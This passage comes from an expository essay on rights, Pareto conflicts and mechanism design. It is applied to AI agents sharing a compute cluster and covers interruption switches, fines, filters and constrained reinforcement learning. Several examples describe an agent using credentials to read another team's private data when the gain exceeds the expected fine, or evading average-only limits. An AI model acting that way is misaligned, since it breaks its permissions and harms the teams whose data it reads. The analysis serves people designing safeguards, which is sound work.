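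Using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies doesn't solve the problem, because Gibbard's rule isn't monotonic. Suppose Angelina really does prefer the judge to staying single, so the rule selects her marriage to Edwin. If she then comes to prefer staying single to the judge, her marriage to Edwin doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. A monotonic rule would still select it, but Gibbard's rule now selects "both stay single".

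### Ignoring meddlesome preferences

Another reply to Sen is that the prude's wish to control someone else's reading and the lewd person's wish to shock the prude should not count. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude all *external preferences*, meaning preferences about what other people do or get. The economist John Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only antisocial ones, such as sadism and envy, but later agreed with Dworkin. If the rule counts only each person's wishes about their own reading, the lewd person reads the book and the prude doesn't.

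But both of them would prefer the prude to read it. Chang therefore combines this approach with Gibbard's, so that the rule satisfies external preferences when doing so harms nobody.

Deciding which preferences to exclude can also be hard. Chang gives the example of someone who lives austerely so that others have more resources. Dworkin would disregard this preference because it depends on a moral view about other people's shares. A planner who disregarded it would have a reason to push the ascetic to consume more, which seems no more liberal than the meddling that the exclusion was meant to prevent. Chang would count such preferences to the extent that they concern how people want to live their own lives.

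Even with a clear definition of meddlesome preferences, the designer still has to identify them. Suppose the prude ranks "lewd reads" last in one state out of disapproval, and in another because the lewd person reads aloud and the noise comes through the walls. A designer who ignores disapproval but not noise might want different outcomes in the two states. But if each person's ranking is the same in both states, no mechanism can produce different outcomes.

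Dworkin recognised a similar problem in democracies, where votes don't show which preferences are external. He proposed protecting in advance the liberties that majorities are especially likely to interfere with, such as free expression and choice in sexual relations. This doesn't require the designer to know anyone's motives, but it brings back fixed rights and therefore Sen's conflict.

### Relying on liberal agents

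The agents could also restrain themselves. Gotoh and colleagues describe a solution, which Sen proposed and Suzumura developed, that relies on a *liberal individual*. Such a person asks society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with what other people want in their own protected affairs.

Suppose the lewd person is liberal in this sense. The prude would rather nobody read the book than be the one to read it, and the lewd person would rather read it than have nobody do so. Together these preferences rank "lewd reads" above "prude reads", so the lewd person stops asking for the prude to read it. Because that demand is no longer unanimous, the lewd person can read the book without violating the Pareto principle, applied only to the preferences the two want counted. Chang notes that one liberal is enough, and that it can be a different person for each decision.

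This solution depends on the agents' values, and a designer who can only set rules doesn't control those values. Having agents report restrained preferences isn't enough either. If the lewd agent still wants the prude to read the book, it will use any action the mechanism allows to make that happen.

Ruling out meddlesome preferences may work less well for other ideas of freedom. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that a version of Sen's paradox also affects the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, and argues that restricting which preferences people may have does not easily resolve this version.

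### Giving up the Pareto principle

Sen concluded that society should sometimes reject an outcome that everyone prefers. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and gave rights priority in every case. He held that people first exercise their rights and society then chooses only among the remaining possibilities. In the book example, the lewd person reads the book, although both people would have preferred that the prude read it.

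The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell consider this drawback decisive. They argue that any principle that gives weight to something other than welfare will sometimes make everyone worse off, and so should not be used to judge policies. Chang objects that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and give it priority over its other principles when they conflict. A designer who adopts such a theory can uphold rights when people disagree, but not in cases like that of the two readers.

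*Rights and Social Choice* (1987) argues that we don't have to choose between rights and the Pareto principle, because the apparent conflict comes either from excessive demands on social choice rules or from a mistaken idea of what rights are. But redefining rights doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. Gotoh and colleagues report that several versions of the paradox return when theorists define a right as a choice of actions instead of as control over a pair of outcomes.

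## Building rights into the rules of the mechanism

A choice liberal rule cannot describe three teams that can each refuse interruptions whatever the others do. Switches that gave them this freedom would fit a different view of rights, which the philosophers Robert Nozick and Peter Gärdenfors and several economists developed. On this view, a right consists of actions open to its holder. Team A has a right to refuse interruptions if it has a switch that refuses them, whatever outcome follows. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, call this the procedural approach. The rules specify what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions, without referring to anyone's preferences.

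### Two people and four shirts

Gibbard imagined two people, here Ann and Bob, who each own a white shirt and a blue one and have a right to choose which to wear. The four possible outcomes are written with Ann's shirt first. On Sen's definition, Bob's right makes him decisive over at least one pair of outcomes that differ only in his shirt, such as white–white and white–blue.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), argue that this definition often conflicts with our ordinary idea of rights. Suppose Ann wants the shirts to match and Bob wants them to differ:

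| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | white–white | blue–blue | white–blue | blue–white |
| Bob | white–blue | blue–white | white–white | blue–blue |

Ann and Bob dress at the same time, neither knows what the other prefers, and each chooses the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad. Ann wears white because the worst outcome with white is her third choice, while the worst with blue is her last. Bob wears white for the same reason. The outcome is white–white, but Bob prefers white–blue, so Sen's definition counts this as a violation of Bob's right even though he chose the shirt he is wearing.

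In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, Pattanaik and Xu (2006) also consider what happens if Ann and Bob are optimists instead, and each picks the shirt that could lead to their favourite outcome. Ann then wears white and Bob wears blue. Their preferences haven't changed, and both outcomes respect their rights, but a social choice rule that depends only on preferences can't require white–white in one case and white–blue in the other.

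The conflict disappears if Bob is decisive only when white–white and white–blue are the only possible outcomes. For example, if Bob knows that Ann's blue shirt is in the wash, he can pick the outcome he prefers. Sen's definition also makes Bob decisive when Ann has a choice, although he then controls his shirt but not the outcome.

### What each person can guarantee

An *effectivity function* describes rights without mentioning preferences, by listing what each person or group can guarantee. A group can guarantee a set of outcomes if its members have actions that keep the result inside that set, whatever everyone else does. For the shirts, the smallest sets are:

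| Who | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Ann | white–white or white–blue (by wearing white); blue–white or blue–blue (by wearing blue) |
| Bob | white–white or blue–white (by wearing white); white–blue or blue–blue (by wearing blue) |
| Ann and Bob together | any single outcome |

They can also guarantee any larger set that contains one of these.

Peleg starts from a constitution, which assigns rights to people and groups and so determines an effectivity function E. A mechanism *represents* the constitution if every group S can guarantee exactly the sets in E(S). Peleg proves that such a mechanism exists if and only if E meets two conditions. First, a group that can guarantee a set can also guarantee every set containing it. Second, if two groups with no members in common can guarantee B₁ and B₂ respectively, together they can guarantee B₁ ∩ B₂, the outcomes in both sets. A constitution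 that let one worker guarantee a smoky office and another guarantee clear air would fail the second condition, because no outcome is in both sets.

Having Ann and Bob choose at the same time represents their shirt rights, but having them choose in turn does not. If Bob sees Ann's shirt before he dresses, he can guarantee that the shirts differ by wearing the other colour, or that they match by copying her. Neither power is on his original list. Ann can still guarantee everything she could before, but given Bob's preferences she will never get the match she wants.

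### Rights that leave no equilibrium

When Ann and Bob choose their shirts at the same time, there is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because Bob wants to change his shirt if the two match and Ann wants to change hers if they differ.

Peleg's proof covers every mechanism that represents these rights, so choosing a different one wouldn't help. Suppose one of them had an equilibrium in which the shirts matched. Ann has no right to guarantee a match, so Bob must have some reply to her strategy that makes the shirts differ, and he would switch to it. If the shirts differed in equilibrium, Ann would likewise switch to a reply that made them match, which she must have because Bob has no right to guarantee a difference.

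The trouble comes from a gap in the rights, since Ann can't guarantee that the shirts match and Bob can't guarantee that they differ. Peleg describes a class of constitutions without such gaps. In these, for any group and any set of outcomes, either the group can guarantee an outcome in the set or everyone else can guarantee one outside it. If such a constitution also meets a condition called convexity, and the number of outcomes is finite, some mechanism represents it and has an equilibrium for all possible preferences. Letting Bob choose second closes the gap in the shirt example and makes white–blue the equilibrium outcome, but it does so by giving Bob more power.

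Peleg suggests allowing random choices or, if that isn't possible, changing the constitution. If Ann and Bob care only about whether the shirts match, each tossing a coin is an equilibrium, and the shirts match half the time.

### Rights that leave everyone worse off

If two agents can each rule out the same outcome, then for some preferences the mechanism has a Nash equilibrium that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome would be better for some agents and worse for none. Peleg derives this result from Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini's *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (1997).

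The reason is the same as in the proof of Hurwicz and Schmeidler's two-agent result. If both agents veto everyone's favourite outcome, nobody can restore it alone, so they can be stuck with their second choice. Ann and Bob can each rule out blue–blue by wearing white, so both might wear white even if both prefer blue–blue. If agents can have any preferences, a mechanism that grants two such vetoes can't implement a rule that always satisfies the weak Pareto principle.

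Here blue–blue is an equilibrium too, so Ann and Bob might still reach it. The teams on the cluster can be less fortunate. Suppose only A and B have jobs running, and each has a switch that allows or refuses interruptions. A team gains 3 credits' worth of work if the other allows interruptions and loses 2 if it allows them itself:

| | B allows | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A allows | A 1, B 1 | A −2, B 3 |
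| A refuses | A 3, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

Each team does better by refusing interruptions, whatever the other team does, so both refuse and get nothing. Each would have gained 1 if both had allowed interruptions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the right to choose a shirt can also produce.

The administrator could add a third setting, "allow if the other team does", under which both teams allow interruptions if both choose it. Both teams could then choose it in equilibrium and gain 1, although both refusing would remain an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, the new mechanism no longer represents the old rights, because each team can now guarantee that both have the same policy, much as Bob could guarantee a match by dressing second. Peleg's condition rules out this extra power even if both teams welcome it.

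### Codes of rights

In Peleg's approach, the rights are given, and the designer looks for a mechanism that respects them. Koray and Yildiz (2018), in *Implementation via rights structures*, instead design the rights themselves, asking which distribution of power would lead to the outcomes a social choice rule accepts.

In the simplest version, a *code of rights* lists, for each pair of outcomes x and y, the groups that may move society from x to y. An outcome is an equilibrium if no group may move society from it to another outcome that all the group's members prefer. The code implements a rule if its equilibria in each state are exactly the outcomes the rule accepts.

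Yildiz (2008), in *Implementation via Code of Rights*, gives an example with two agents and two states:

| | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |
| State 2 | c, a, b | b, c, a | b |

As with the two textbooks, no mechanism can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium, because agent 1 would need a strategy that guarantees a and agent 2 would need one that guarantees b.

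A code of rights can implement this objective. Only agent 1 may leave a, only agent 2 may leave b, and either may leave c. In state 1, agent 1 stays at a, its favourite. Agent 2 would leave b for c, and agent 1 would leave c for a, so a is the only equilibrium. In state 2, agent 2 stays at b, agent 1 would leave a for c, and agent 2 would leave c for b, so b is the only equilibrium. This works because an agent's powers can depend on the current outcome, so agent 2 can have a veto at b but not at a.

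But this works only if the agents are short-sighted. In state 1, agent 2 leaves b to get c, its favourite. Agent 1 would then move from c to a, which agent 2 likes least. If agent 2 looked two moves ahead, it would stay at b, and the wrong outcome would persist. Likewise, in state 2, a far-sighted agent 1 would stay at a. Capable AI agents would probably look that far ahead. *Implementation in largest consistent set via rights structures* (Korpela, Lombardi and Vartiainen, 2021) uses a definition of stability that allows for such foresight, and shows that when transfers are possible, every Maskin monotonic rule has a rights structure that implements it.

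Codes of this simple kind can still implement only Maskin monotonic rules, because no group gains a new reason to leave an outcome that hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking. They therefore can't implement the Borda count, which isn't Maskin monotonic.

Codes can also fail where an ordinary mechanism works. In another of Yildiz's examples, the rule accepts a in one state where agent 2 prefers b, and in another where agent 2 prefers c. Agent 2 therefore can't have the right to move from a to b or c. In a third state, a is agent 1's favourite and agent 2's last choice, and the rule rejects it. Only agent 2 wants to leave a, but agent 2 has no right to, so a remains an equilibrium even though the rule rejects it. Yildiz notes that codes can implement every Nash-implementable rule if they attach rights to a wider set of situations instead of to the outcomes themselves.

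### Whether the procedure matters in itself

The designer chooses a code of rights for the outcomes it produces, not to protect liberty. Agent 1 has the right to leave *a* because this produces the intended equilibria, even if *a* has nothing to do with agent 1's own affairs.

Standard implementation theory is similar. Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge that mechanisms can represent rights, but call their notion of implementation consequentialist because a mechanism's precise structure doesn't matter as long as its equilibrium outcomes are optimal. Suppose a planner asked Ann and Bob for their preferences and then told them which shirts to wear. If this led to the same outcomes as letting them dress themselves, the two mechanisms would be equally good by this standard. On the procedural view, only letting them dress themselves gives them a right to choose their shirts.

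Sen replies that the procedural view can't leave results out either. *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2008) quotes a 1992 passage in which Sen warns against being "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" and asks why a society should permit some actions and not others. Sen argues that examining the reasons for permitting them shows the link with his own definition.

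In Suzumura and Yoshihara's example, a smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. The smoker most wants to smoke alone, but would rather smoke with the non-smoker there than not smoke. The non-smoker most wants them both to stay without anyone smoking, but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the railway company allows the smoker to smoke and the non-smoker to leave, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If smoking requires the non-smoker's permission, nobody smokes. Both sets of rules give each passenger actions to choose from, so defining rights as available actions doesn't determine which set the company should adopt. It is hard to see how the company could choose without considering the outcome for each passenger.

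People might still care about the procedure as well as the result. Arrow observed that someone might prefer to reach a given distribution through a free market rather than through government rationing. Suzumura and Yoshihara therefore let people rank pairs of an outcome and the mechanism that produced it. Society uses these rankings to choose a mechanism, which people then play. Suzumura and Yoshihara find conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose a mechanism that is liberal and efficient and has an equilibrium whatever people's preferences turn out to be.

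Another difficulty, which Pattanaik and Xu raise, is that many rights restrict other people's motives. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because the worker is Muslim. A list of permitted actions that includes "dismiss the worker" can't express this restriction. They consider regulating whole strategies instead. The employer could then plan to dismiss the worker regardless of religion, or to keep the worker regardless of religion, but could not make dismissal depend on religion.

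A threat can also violate a right even if no one carries it out. Suppose the administrator plans to cut the budget of any team that refuses interruptions, and team A allows them. If A would have refused without the threat, the threat has violated its right, even though the administrator never cuts its budget. If A would have allowed interruptions anyway, Pattanaik and Xu's reasoning implies that the plan only creates a potential violation. We need to know A's preferences to tell these cases apart, even though we could describe the right without them.

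### What a switch secures

Despite these problems, a permission can guarantee that a team's job is interrupted only with the team's consent, which a reward can't do. Suppose team A would lose 10 credits' worth of work if interrupted, and B's agent bids 1,000 credits for A's chips. Under the VCG mechanism, B wins and the scheduler stops A's job. If A has a switch, A can refuse the interruption, whether B's bid reflects a real emergency or faulty training, and whether or not the agents play an equilibrium. The administrator can verify this guarantee by reading the rules, without knowing any agent's payoff.

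If B's emergency is real, a refusal wastes 990 credits of value. The administrator could reduce this risk by letting A sell its permission, say for 500 credits, but A would then have a different kind of right. McQuillin and Sugden show that an effectivity function can't represent the difference. In one of their examples, a worker who is free to choose whether to attend church takes a job in a mine. Under one set of rules, the employment contract determines whether the worker attends, and any later change needs the employer's consent. Under the other, the worker stays free to decide. At the outset, the worker, the employer and the two together can guarantee the same outcomes under both sets of rules.

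The difference matters for AI agents because the agent holding the switch may not share its team's aims. If training has made A's agent overvalue credits, it might sell its permission for 5 credits and cost the team 10. The administrator could prohibit such sales, or give the switch to the engineers instead of their agent.

The guarantee also depends on everyone following the rules, and McQuillin and Sugden point out that the procedural approach assumes this. A scheduler can enforce the rules by ignoring any request to interrupt a job whose switch is set to no. But if B's agent has credentials that let it stop A's job directly, the guarantee fails. The administrator then has to make B's agent unwilling to use those credentials, for example with a penalty.

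## Writing a prohibition as a penalty

Suppose B's agent also has credentials that let it read team A's private data. The administrator has forbidden this but can't block it, so she writes the prohibition into the agent's payoff as a fine. If the data are worth 12 credits to the agent and the fine is 10, the agent reads them, pays the fine and is still 2 credits better off.

Any fine above 12 works if the administrator catches every violation. If the administrator catches only one in five, the agent expects to pay a fifth of the fine, so the fine has to exceed 60. If there is no limit to what private data might be worth, no finite fine is enough, because some data could always be worth more than a fifth of it.

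Very large fines also discourage legitimate work. Suppose a maintenance job is worth 5 credits to an agent, and the agent has a 1% chance of accidentally opening a private file while doing it. With a fine of 3,000 credits and the same detection rate, the job costs the agent 6 credits in expected fines, so it refuses the job.

### Fines without limit

*Bounded Morality* (2026) represents rule-based ethics by assigning a payoff of minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule, so no gain can outweigh a violation. But a plan with even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule then has the same expected payoff, minus infinity, as a plan that is certain to break it. If every option carried some risk, an agent would have no basis for choosing.

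Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, solve this problem by using two numbers instead of one. They call an outcome infinitely bad if any gamble with some chance of it is worse than every safe option. Such a preference violates continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose an agent prefers 12 credits to 5, and 5 credits to a violation. Continuity requires some gamble between 12 credits and a violation to be exactly as good as 5 credits for certain. If a violation is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the agent must then compare options by their probability of avoiding a violation, and use expected gains only to break ties.

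This agent can tell a small risk from a large one, but it would give up any amount of useful work to reduce its risk from 1% to 0.99%. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such strict priorities suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

### A price, a goal and a constraint

The administrator also has to decide what the prohibition is meant to do. It could let an agent commit the act if the agent is willing to accept the penalty. It could give every agent the goal of minimising the total number of violations, whoever commits them. Or it could be a *constraint* on each agent's own acts. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021) defines a constraint as forbidding an act even when committing it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something morally comparable.

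These three versions lead to different behaviour. Suppose B's agent could read one private file in each of the following situations, and the administrator detects every violation:

| Why B's agent might read the file | Price of 10 credits | Fewest violations overall | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file is worth 12 credits | reads | refuses | refuses |
| It contains a password that would stop two other agents from each reading a private file | refuses | reads | refuses |
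| It contains a password that would stop a process B's agent started by mistake, which will read two private files | reads | reads | refuses |

In the second situation, an agent that minimizes total violations commits one to prevent two. The agent facing a penalty refuses, but only because it doesn't pay for other agents' violations. In the third situation, the penalized agent would have to pay for both files read by its own process, so it reads one file to save 10 credits.

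Nozick, whose view Portmore discusses, argues that people are separate individuals, so sacrificing one person for others benefits the others but doesn't compensate the person sacrificed. This is a reason to refuse even when two people's privacy is at stake instead of one, though refusing can seem perverse. Kant similarly distinguished things with a price, which we may exchange for something equivalent, from persons, whose dignity has no equivalent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes this idea in a written constitution that prohibits a rule-following AI agent from violating a constraint, even to prevent similar or greater violations by others.

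A constraint can permit an act when the stakes are high enough. In one of Portmore's examples, someone can spin a wheel that will save 499 people but has a 50% chance of killing a bystander. A constraint might permit a risk of killing someone only if the number of lives saved is at least 1,000 times that risk. At a 50% risk, the act must save at least 500 people, so this constraint forbids spinning the wheel. The administrator could likewise permit an agent to read private data if doing so would prevent a disaster of at least a specified size.

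*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares agents in simulated rescue missions where a norm forbids entering hazardous areas. When crossing these areas took extra time, the utilitarian agent broke the norm most often, in order to rescue more people. Agents with a built-in constraint never broke it. An agent that combined the constraint with utilitarian reasoning rescued more people than the purely utilitarian agent or the purely rule-following one. But avoiding hazards saved time in these missions, so the result doesn't show that agents can follow a constraint without rescuing fewer people when breaking it would help.

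### Recasting a rule as a goal

Many philosophers think that we can rewrite any moral theory as an instruction to maximise something, a strategy called *consequentialising*. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) describes a method in which we include in the description of an outcome everything that is relevant, under the theory, to whether an act is right. We then rank outcomes so that the best available one always results from an act the theory permits. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise becomes a bad part of the outcome.

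The ban on reading private data can be written as a penalty only if the outcome specifies who read the data. Each agent can then put its own goal, such as "I read no private data", ahead of reducing other agents' violations. B's agent would therefore refuse to commit one violation to prevent two by others. Philosophers call such a goal *agent-relative*.

This is still not enough in the third situation, where B's agent would be responsible for two violations later unless it commits one now. The goal must also be *time-relative*, so that the agent gives most weight to not reading private data now. Ordinary rewards don't do this, because an agent that maximises their sum over time will accept one penalty now to avoid two equal penalties soon afterwards.

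Portmore considers the recast version better than a separate list of forbidden acts. Most people think that some rules, such as the one against breaking promises, have exceptions when enough is at stake. If keeping a promise is one of an agent's goals, the agent can weigh it against other goals, and we can explain why it usually outweighs them and why it sometimes doesn't. A theorist who rejects such weighing must write every exception into the definition of the forbidden act, as in the example of the wheel.

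One objection is that the recast theory gives the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Defenders of constraints think an agent should aim not to read A's data because reading them would wrong A. On the recast theory, reading them is wrong because it leads to a worse outcome. Brown compares recasting a theory in this way to being hired to paint a red house blue and building a blue copy next door instead. A designer who cares only about behaviour might accept the recast theory, but would still have to know its verdicts to choose the payoffs.

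Brown also argues that some theories, such as those with constraints, can't be recast at all if everyone must rank outcomes in the same way. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues instead that a shared ranking can accommodate constraints if each agent assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective. Another of Brown's examples is a theory that allows moral dilemmas, where every available act is wrong. When an agent has finitely many options, at least one has the highest payoff, so a theory that permits whatever maximises the payoff can't forbid them all.

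### When everyone prefers the violation

The administrator could also count violations when evaluating outcomes for the whole company. Suppose three teams each have a welfare of 10, and the administrator's score is total welfare minus 5 for each unauthorised reading. Without a violation, the score is 30. If B's agent reads A's data and every team stays as well off as before, the score is 25. If each team also gets a bonus worth 1 unit of welfare, the score rises to 28. All three teams prefer the violation with the bonus, but the administrator still prefers no violation.

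Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, show that this problem is general. They assume that a method of assessment ranks complete descriptions of the world by giving each a number, and that this number changes continuously as people receive more of some good they all want. If the number depends on anything besides people's welfare, the method must sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone strictly prefers.

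The proof supposes that the score depends on something other than welfare. Then there must be two outcomes, x and y, where each person is as well off in x as in y but x scores higher. If everyone in y gets a little more of the good, they all prefer y to x. But the score is continuous, so if the added amount is small enough, x still scores higher.

The theorem doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. An administrator might never encounter a violation that benefits every team, including the one whose data the agent reads.

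In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang rejects the continuity assumption. If the Pareto principle takes priority over fairness, as he proposes, even a tiny bonus for everyone can reverse the decision.

The simplest rule of this kind can go round in circles. Suppose that when teams disagree, the administrator picks the outcome with fewer violations, and uses total welfare to break ties:

| Outcome | A's welfare | B's welfare | C's welfare | Violations |
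|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| y | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| z | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The administrator picks y over x because everyone prefers y, x over z because x has higher total welfare, and z over y because z involves no violation. Chang proposes other methods that satisfy the Pareto principle and give a consistent ranking, but they violate continuity and an independence condition, both of which he considers too restrictive.

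Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang raised a different objection in 2003. The theorem holds people's preferences fixed, but social choice theorists usually define welfarism as also requiring the same ranking of welfare levels whatever people's preferences are. Extending the theorem that far takes further assumptions, including transitivity and independence. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply but consider this irrelevant to their purpose. The principle that punishment should fit the crime, for example, like the ban on reading private data, already distinguishes between two outcomes in a single society when each person is equally well off in both.

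Welfarism also has the drawback of ignoring how people gain or lose welfare. In an example from Sen that Chang discusses, a poor person gains at a richer person's expense, either because the government redistributes wealth or because it lets the poor person torture the richer one for pleasure. If each person's welfare is the same in both cases, a welfarist must consider the two cases equally good. Many people would rather accept an occasional conflict with the Pareto principle than accept that conclusion.

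### What people will pay for rights

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem leaves room for rights that people themselves care about, because those concerns can be part of their welfare. *Preferences for Rights* (Caspi, Gilman and Rafkin, 2024) tested for such concerns with 1,800 online participants, who made decisions about goods for low-income people in Memphis, Tennessee. The goods included legal help and healthcare, which people often claim as rights, as well as bus tickets and gym memberships. The healthcare choices were hypothetical, but the researchers carried out some of the others.

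In one experiment, a lottery had already given a good to one of two people in the same position, neither of whom knew the result. Participants could pay to stop the researchers from rerunning the lottery. Someone who cared only about the recipients' welfare would pay nothing, because a new lottery would be just as good on average. But 53% of participants were willing to pay when the good was legal help or healthcare, compared with 46% for the other goods.

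In another experiment, recipients could be offered a choice between a good and cash. Among participants who were at least 90% sure that the recipient would take the cash, 55% would pay to offer this choice instead of simply giving the cash when the good was legal help or healthcare, compared with 39% for the other goods. Of the participants who made decisions about legal help or healthcare, 73% were willing to pay in at least one of the two experiments. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, so the gaps between the two kinds of goods are stronger evidence than the totals.

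These results suggest that many people value rights for more than their effects on welfare. They don't show that people treat rights as constraints. Participants put finite amounts on rights, as if rights had a price, but the experiments measured willingness to pay and could hardly have shown anything else. The experiments also concerned rights to receive something. A person who would pay a few dollars to protect someone's access to a lawyer might refuse any sum to read that person's private messages.

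Putting a price on a prohibition can also change its meaning. In *Ethics and Market Design* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li cites the medieval Church's sale of indulgences, which reduced the punishment for sins. Buyer and seller both agreed to the trade, but it altered the meaning of a sacred ritual. Li suggests that market designers may often do better to treat such norms as constraints than to convert them into preferences. For example, Stanford's economics department lets graduate students choose offices in turn instead of bidding for them, which preserves an egalitarian norm.

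### What a single reward can express

If the administrator trains an agent by reinforcement learning, the fine becomes part of its *reward function*, which gives the agent a number for each action. The standard kind, a *Markov* reward, depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Researchers have often assumed that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of such rewards.

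Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that it can't. One of their examples has the same structure as the following case. An agent uses server 1 or server 2 by day, and again chooses between them by night. The rule is to use each server once. Let d₁ and d₂ be the rewards for using each server by day, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards by night. If both permitted plans earn the highest possible total M, then

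d₁ + n₂ = M and d₂ + n₁ = M.

The two forbidden plans earn d₁ + n₁ and d₂ + n₂. These also add up to 2M, and neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes both permitted plans optimal therefore makes the forbidden plans optimal too. The problem disappears if the agent's current situation includes which server it used last, because the reward can then penalise using that server again.

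Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or shows that none exists. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, and under nearly all conditions some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

A limit on violations causes a further difficulty. Suppose the administrator wants as much work as possible from the agent, with at most one violation per 1,000 jobs:

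| Policy | Work done | Violations per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 11 | 1 |
| Reckless | 14 | 2 |

The moderate policy is best because the reckless one exceeds the limit. But no fixed penalty ranks the moderate policy first, because it beats the cautious policy only if the penalty per violation is less than 1, and beats the reckless policy only if the penalty is more than 3.

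Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. A single Markov reward can rank all policies the same way as an objective with several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. This rules out limits on violations, strict priorities and maximin, except in trivial cases.

If the administrator wants one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments, so Skalse and Abate argue that the reward also needs to rank imperfect policies correctly.

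More recent work studies alternatives. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several ways of specifying goals that can express more than a Markov reward, including constraints, strict priorities and temporal logic, which can describe the order of events. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps a single reward for the agent's task but adds obligations and prohibitions as logical constraints. For example, these could require a robot to respect private spaces without assigning a numerical penalty to each intrusion.

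### Penalties and constraints in training

Many developers still use fixed penalties because they are easy to add to ordinary training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. A penalty doesn't specify how many violations are acceptable, so developers have to find a suitable penalty size by trial and error. In one example, getting a neural network to meet a size limit took seven training runs with a penalty, but only one with a method that used the limit directly.

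They also point out that a stated limit makes developers easier to hold to account. Anyone who reads the specification can see that a company has raised its limit from zero violations to one, whereas lowering a penalty from 60 to 50 may look like a technical adjustment.

*CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as those based on the square of the excess, usually match a constraint exactly only as they grow without limit. Suppose each megabyte of private data is worth 12 credits to an agent, and the penalty is k times the square of the megabytes it reads. The agent gains most by reading 6/k megabytes, so a larger k reduces the violation but never eliminates it. A penalty of more than 12 credits per megabyte would eliminate it in this example, but such exact solutions require special conditions.

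An alternative is to adjust the penalty during training. The *Lagrangian* method raises the penalty while violations exceed the limit and can lower it when they fall below that limit. Ramirez and colleagues show that a version of this method can find solutions that no fixed penalty can. But they acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that an agent that meets a limit in training may exceed it on new data.

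An adjustable penalty may also control only average violations. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (November 2026), a study of heating and cooling systems, the Lagrangian method limited average violations during training but not violations at each step. An agent trained this way could stay within its limit and still read A's data on the few occasions when the data were most valuable.

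The heating study also tested *projection*, which uses a model to predict which actions will meet the requirement and replaces the others before they take effect. On the cluster, a filter could block queries it predicts will expose private data, however much the agent would gain from them. This is closer to a constraint than to a fine, but it protects A only if the filter detects such queries.

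## Changing what the agents want

Fines and filters don't change an agent's aims. A company that trains its own agents can also try to change those aims, so that B's agent doesn't want to read A's data. Agents with better motives still need rules, because even agents that care about each other need some way to choose between plans, and the administrator still doesn't know what their teams need. But better motives change the set of objectives that rules can implement, sometimes for the worse. One well-studied form of altruism shrinks this set, while a very slight preference for honesty makes it much larger.

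### Agents that look after each other

In the interruption game described earlier, self-interested agents both refuse interruptions and gain nothing. If the administrator instead trains each agent to do whatever is best for the other team, A allows interruptions, because this gives B's team 3 more credits whatever B does. B does the same for A's team, and each team gains 1 credit.

This is a *Berge equilibrium*, which the mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. No agent would be better off if the others changed their messages, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no agent would be better off if it changed its own. Formally, let g(m) be the outcome of the messages m, and let m₋ᵢ be everyone's messages except agent i's. Then m is a Berge equilibrium in state θ if, in that state, every agent i ranks g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) at least as high as g(mᵢ, m′₋ᵢ) for every possible m′₋ᵢ.

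Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) consider Berge equilibrium a compelling model of cooperation in social dilemmas, but it is hard to satisfy with more than two agents. If C has one spare block of chips and both A and B want it, C can't do the best for both, so there is no Berge equilibrium. *Berge equilibria and the equilibria of the altruistic game* notes that these equilibria are rarely guaranteed to exist.

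### Why altruists can be harder to organise

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, from August 2026, examines which rules a designer can implement if the agents play Berge equilibria. Suppose three agents rank three upgrade plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | b | c |
| B | b | c | a |
| C | c | a | b |

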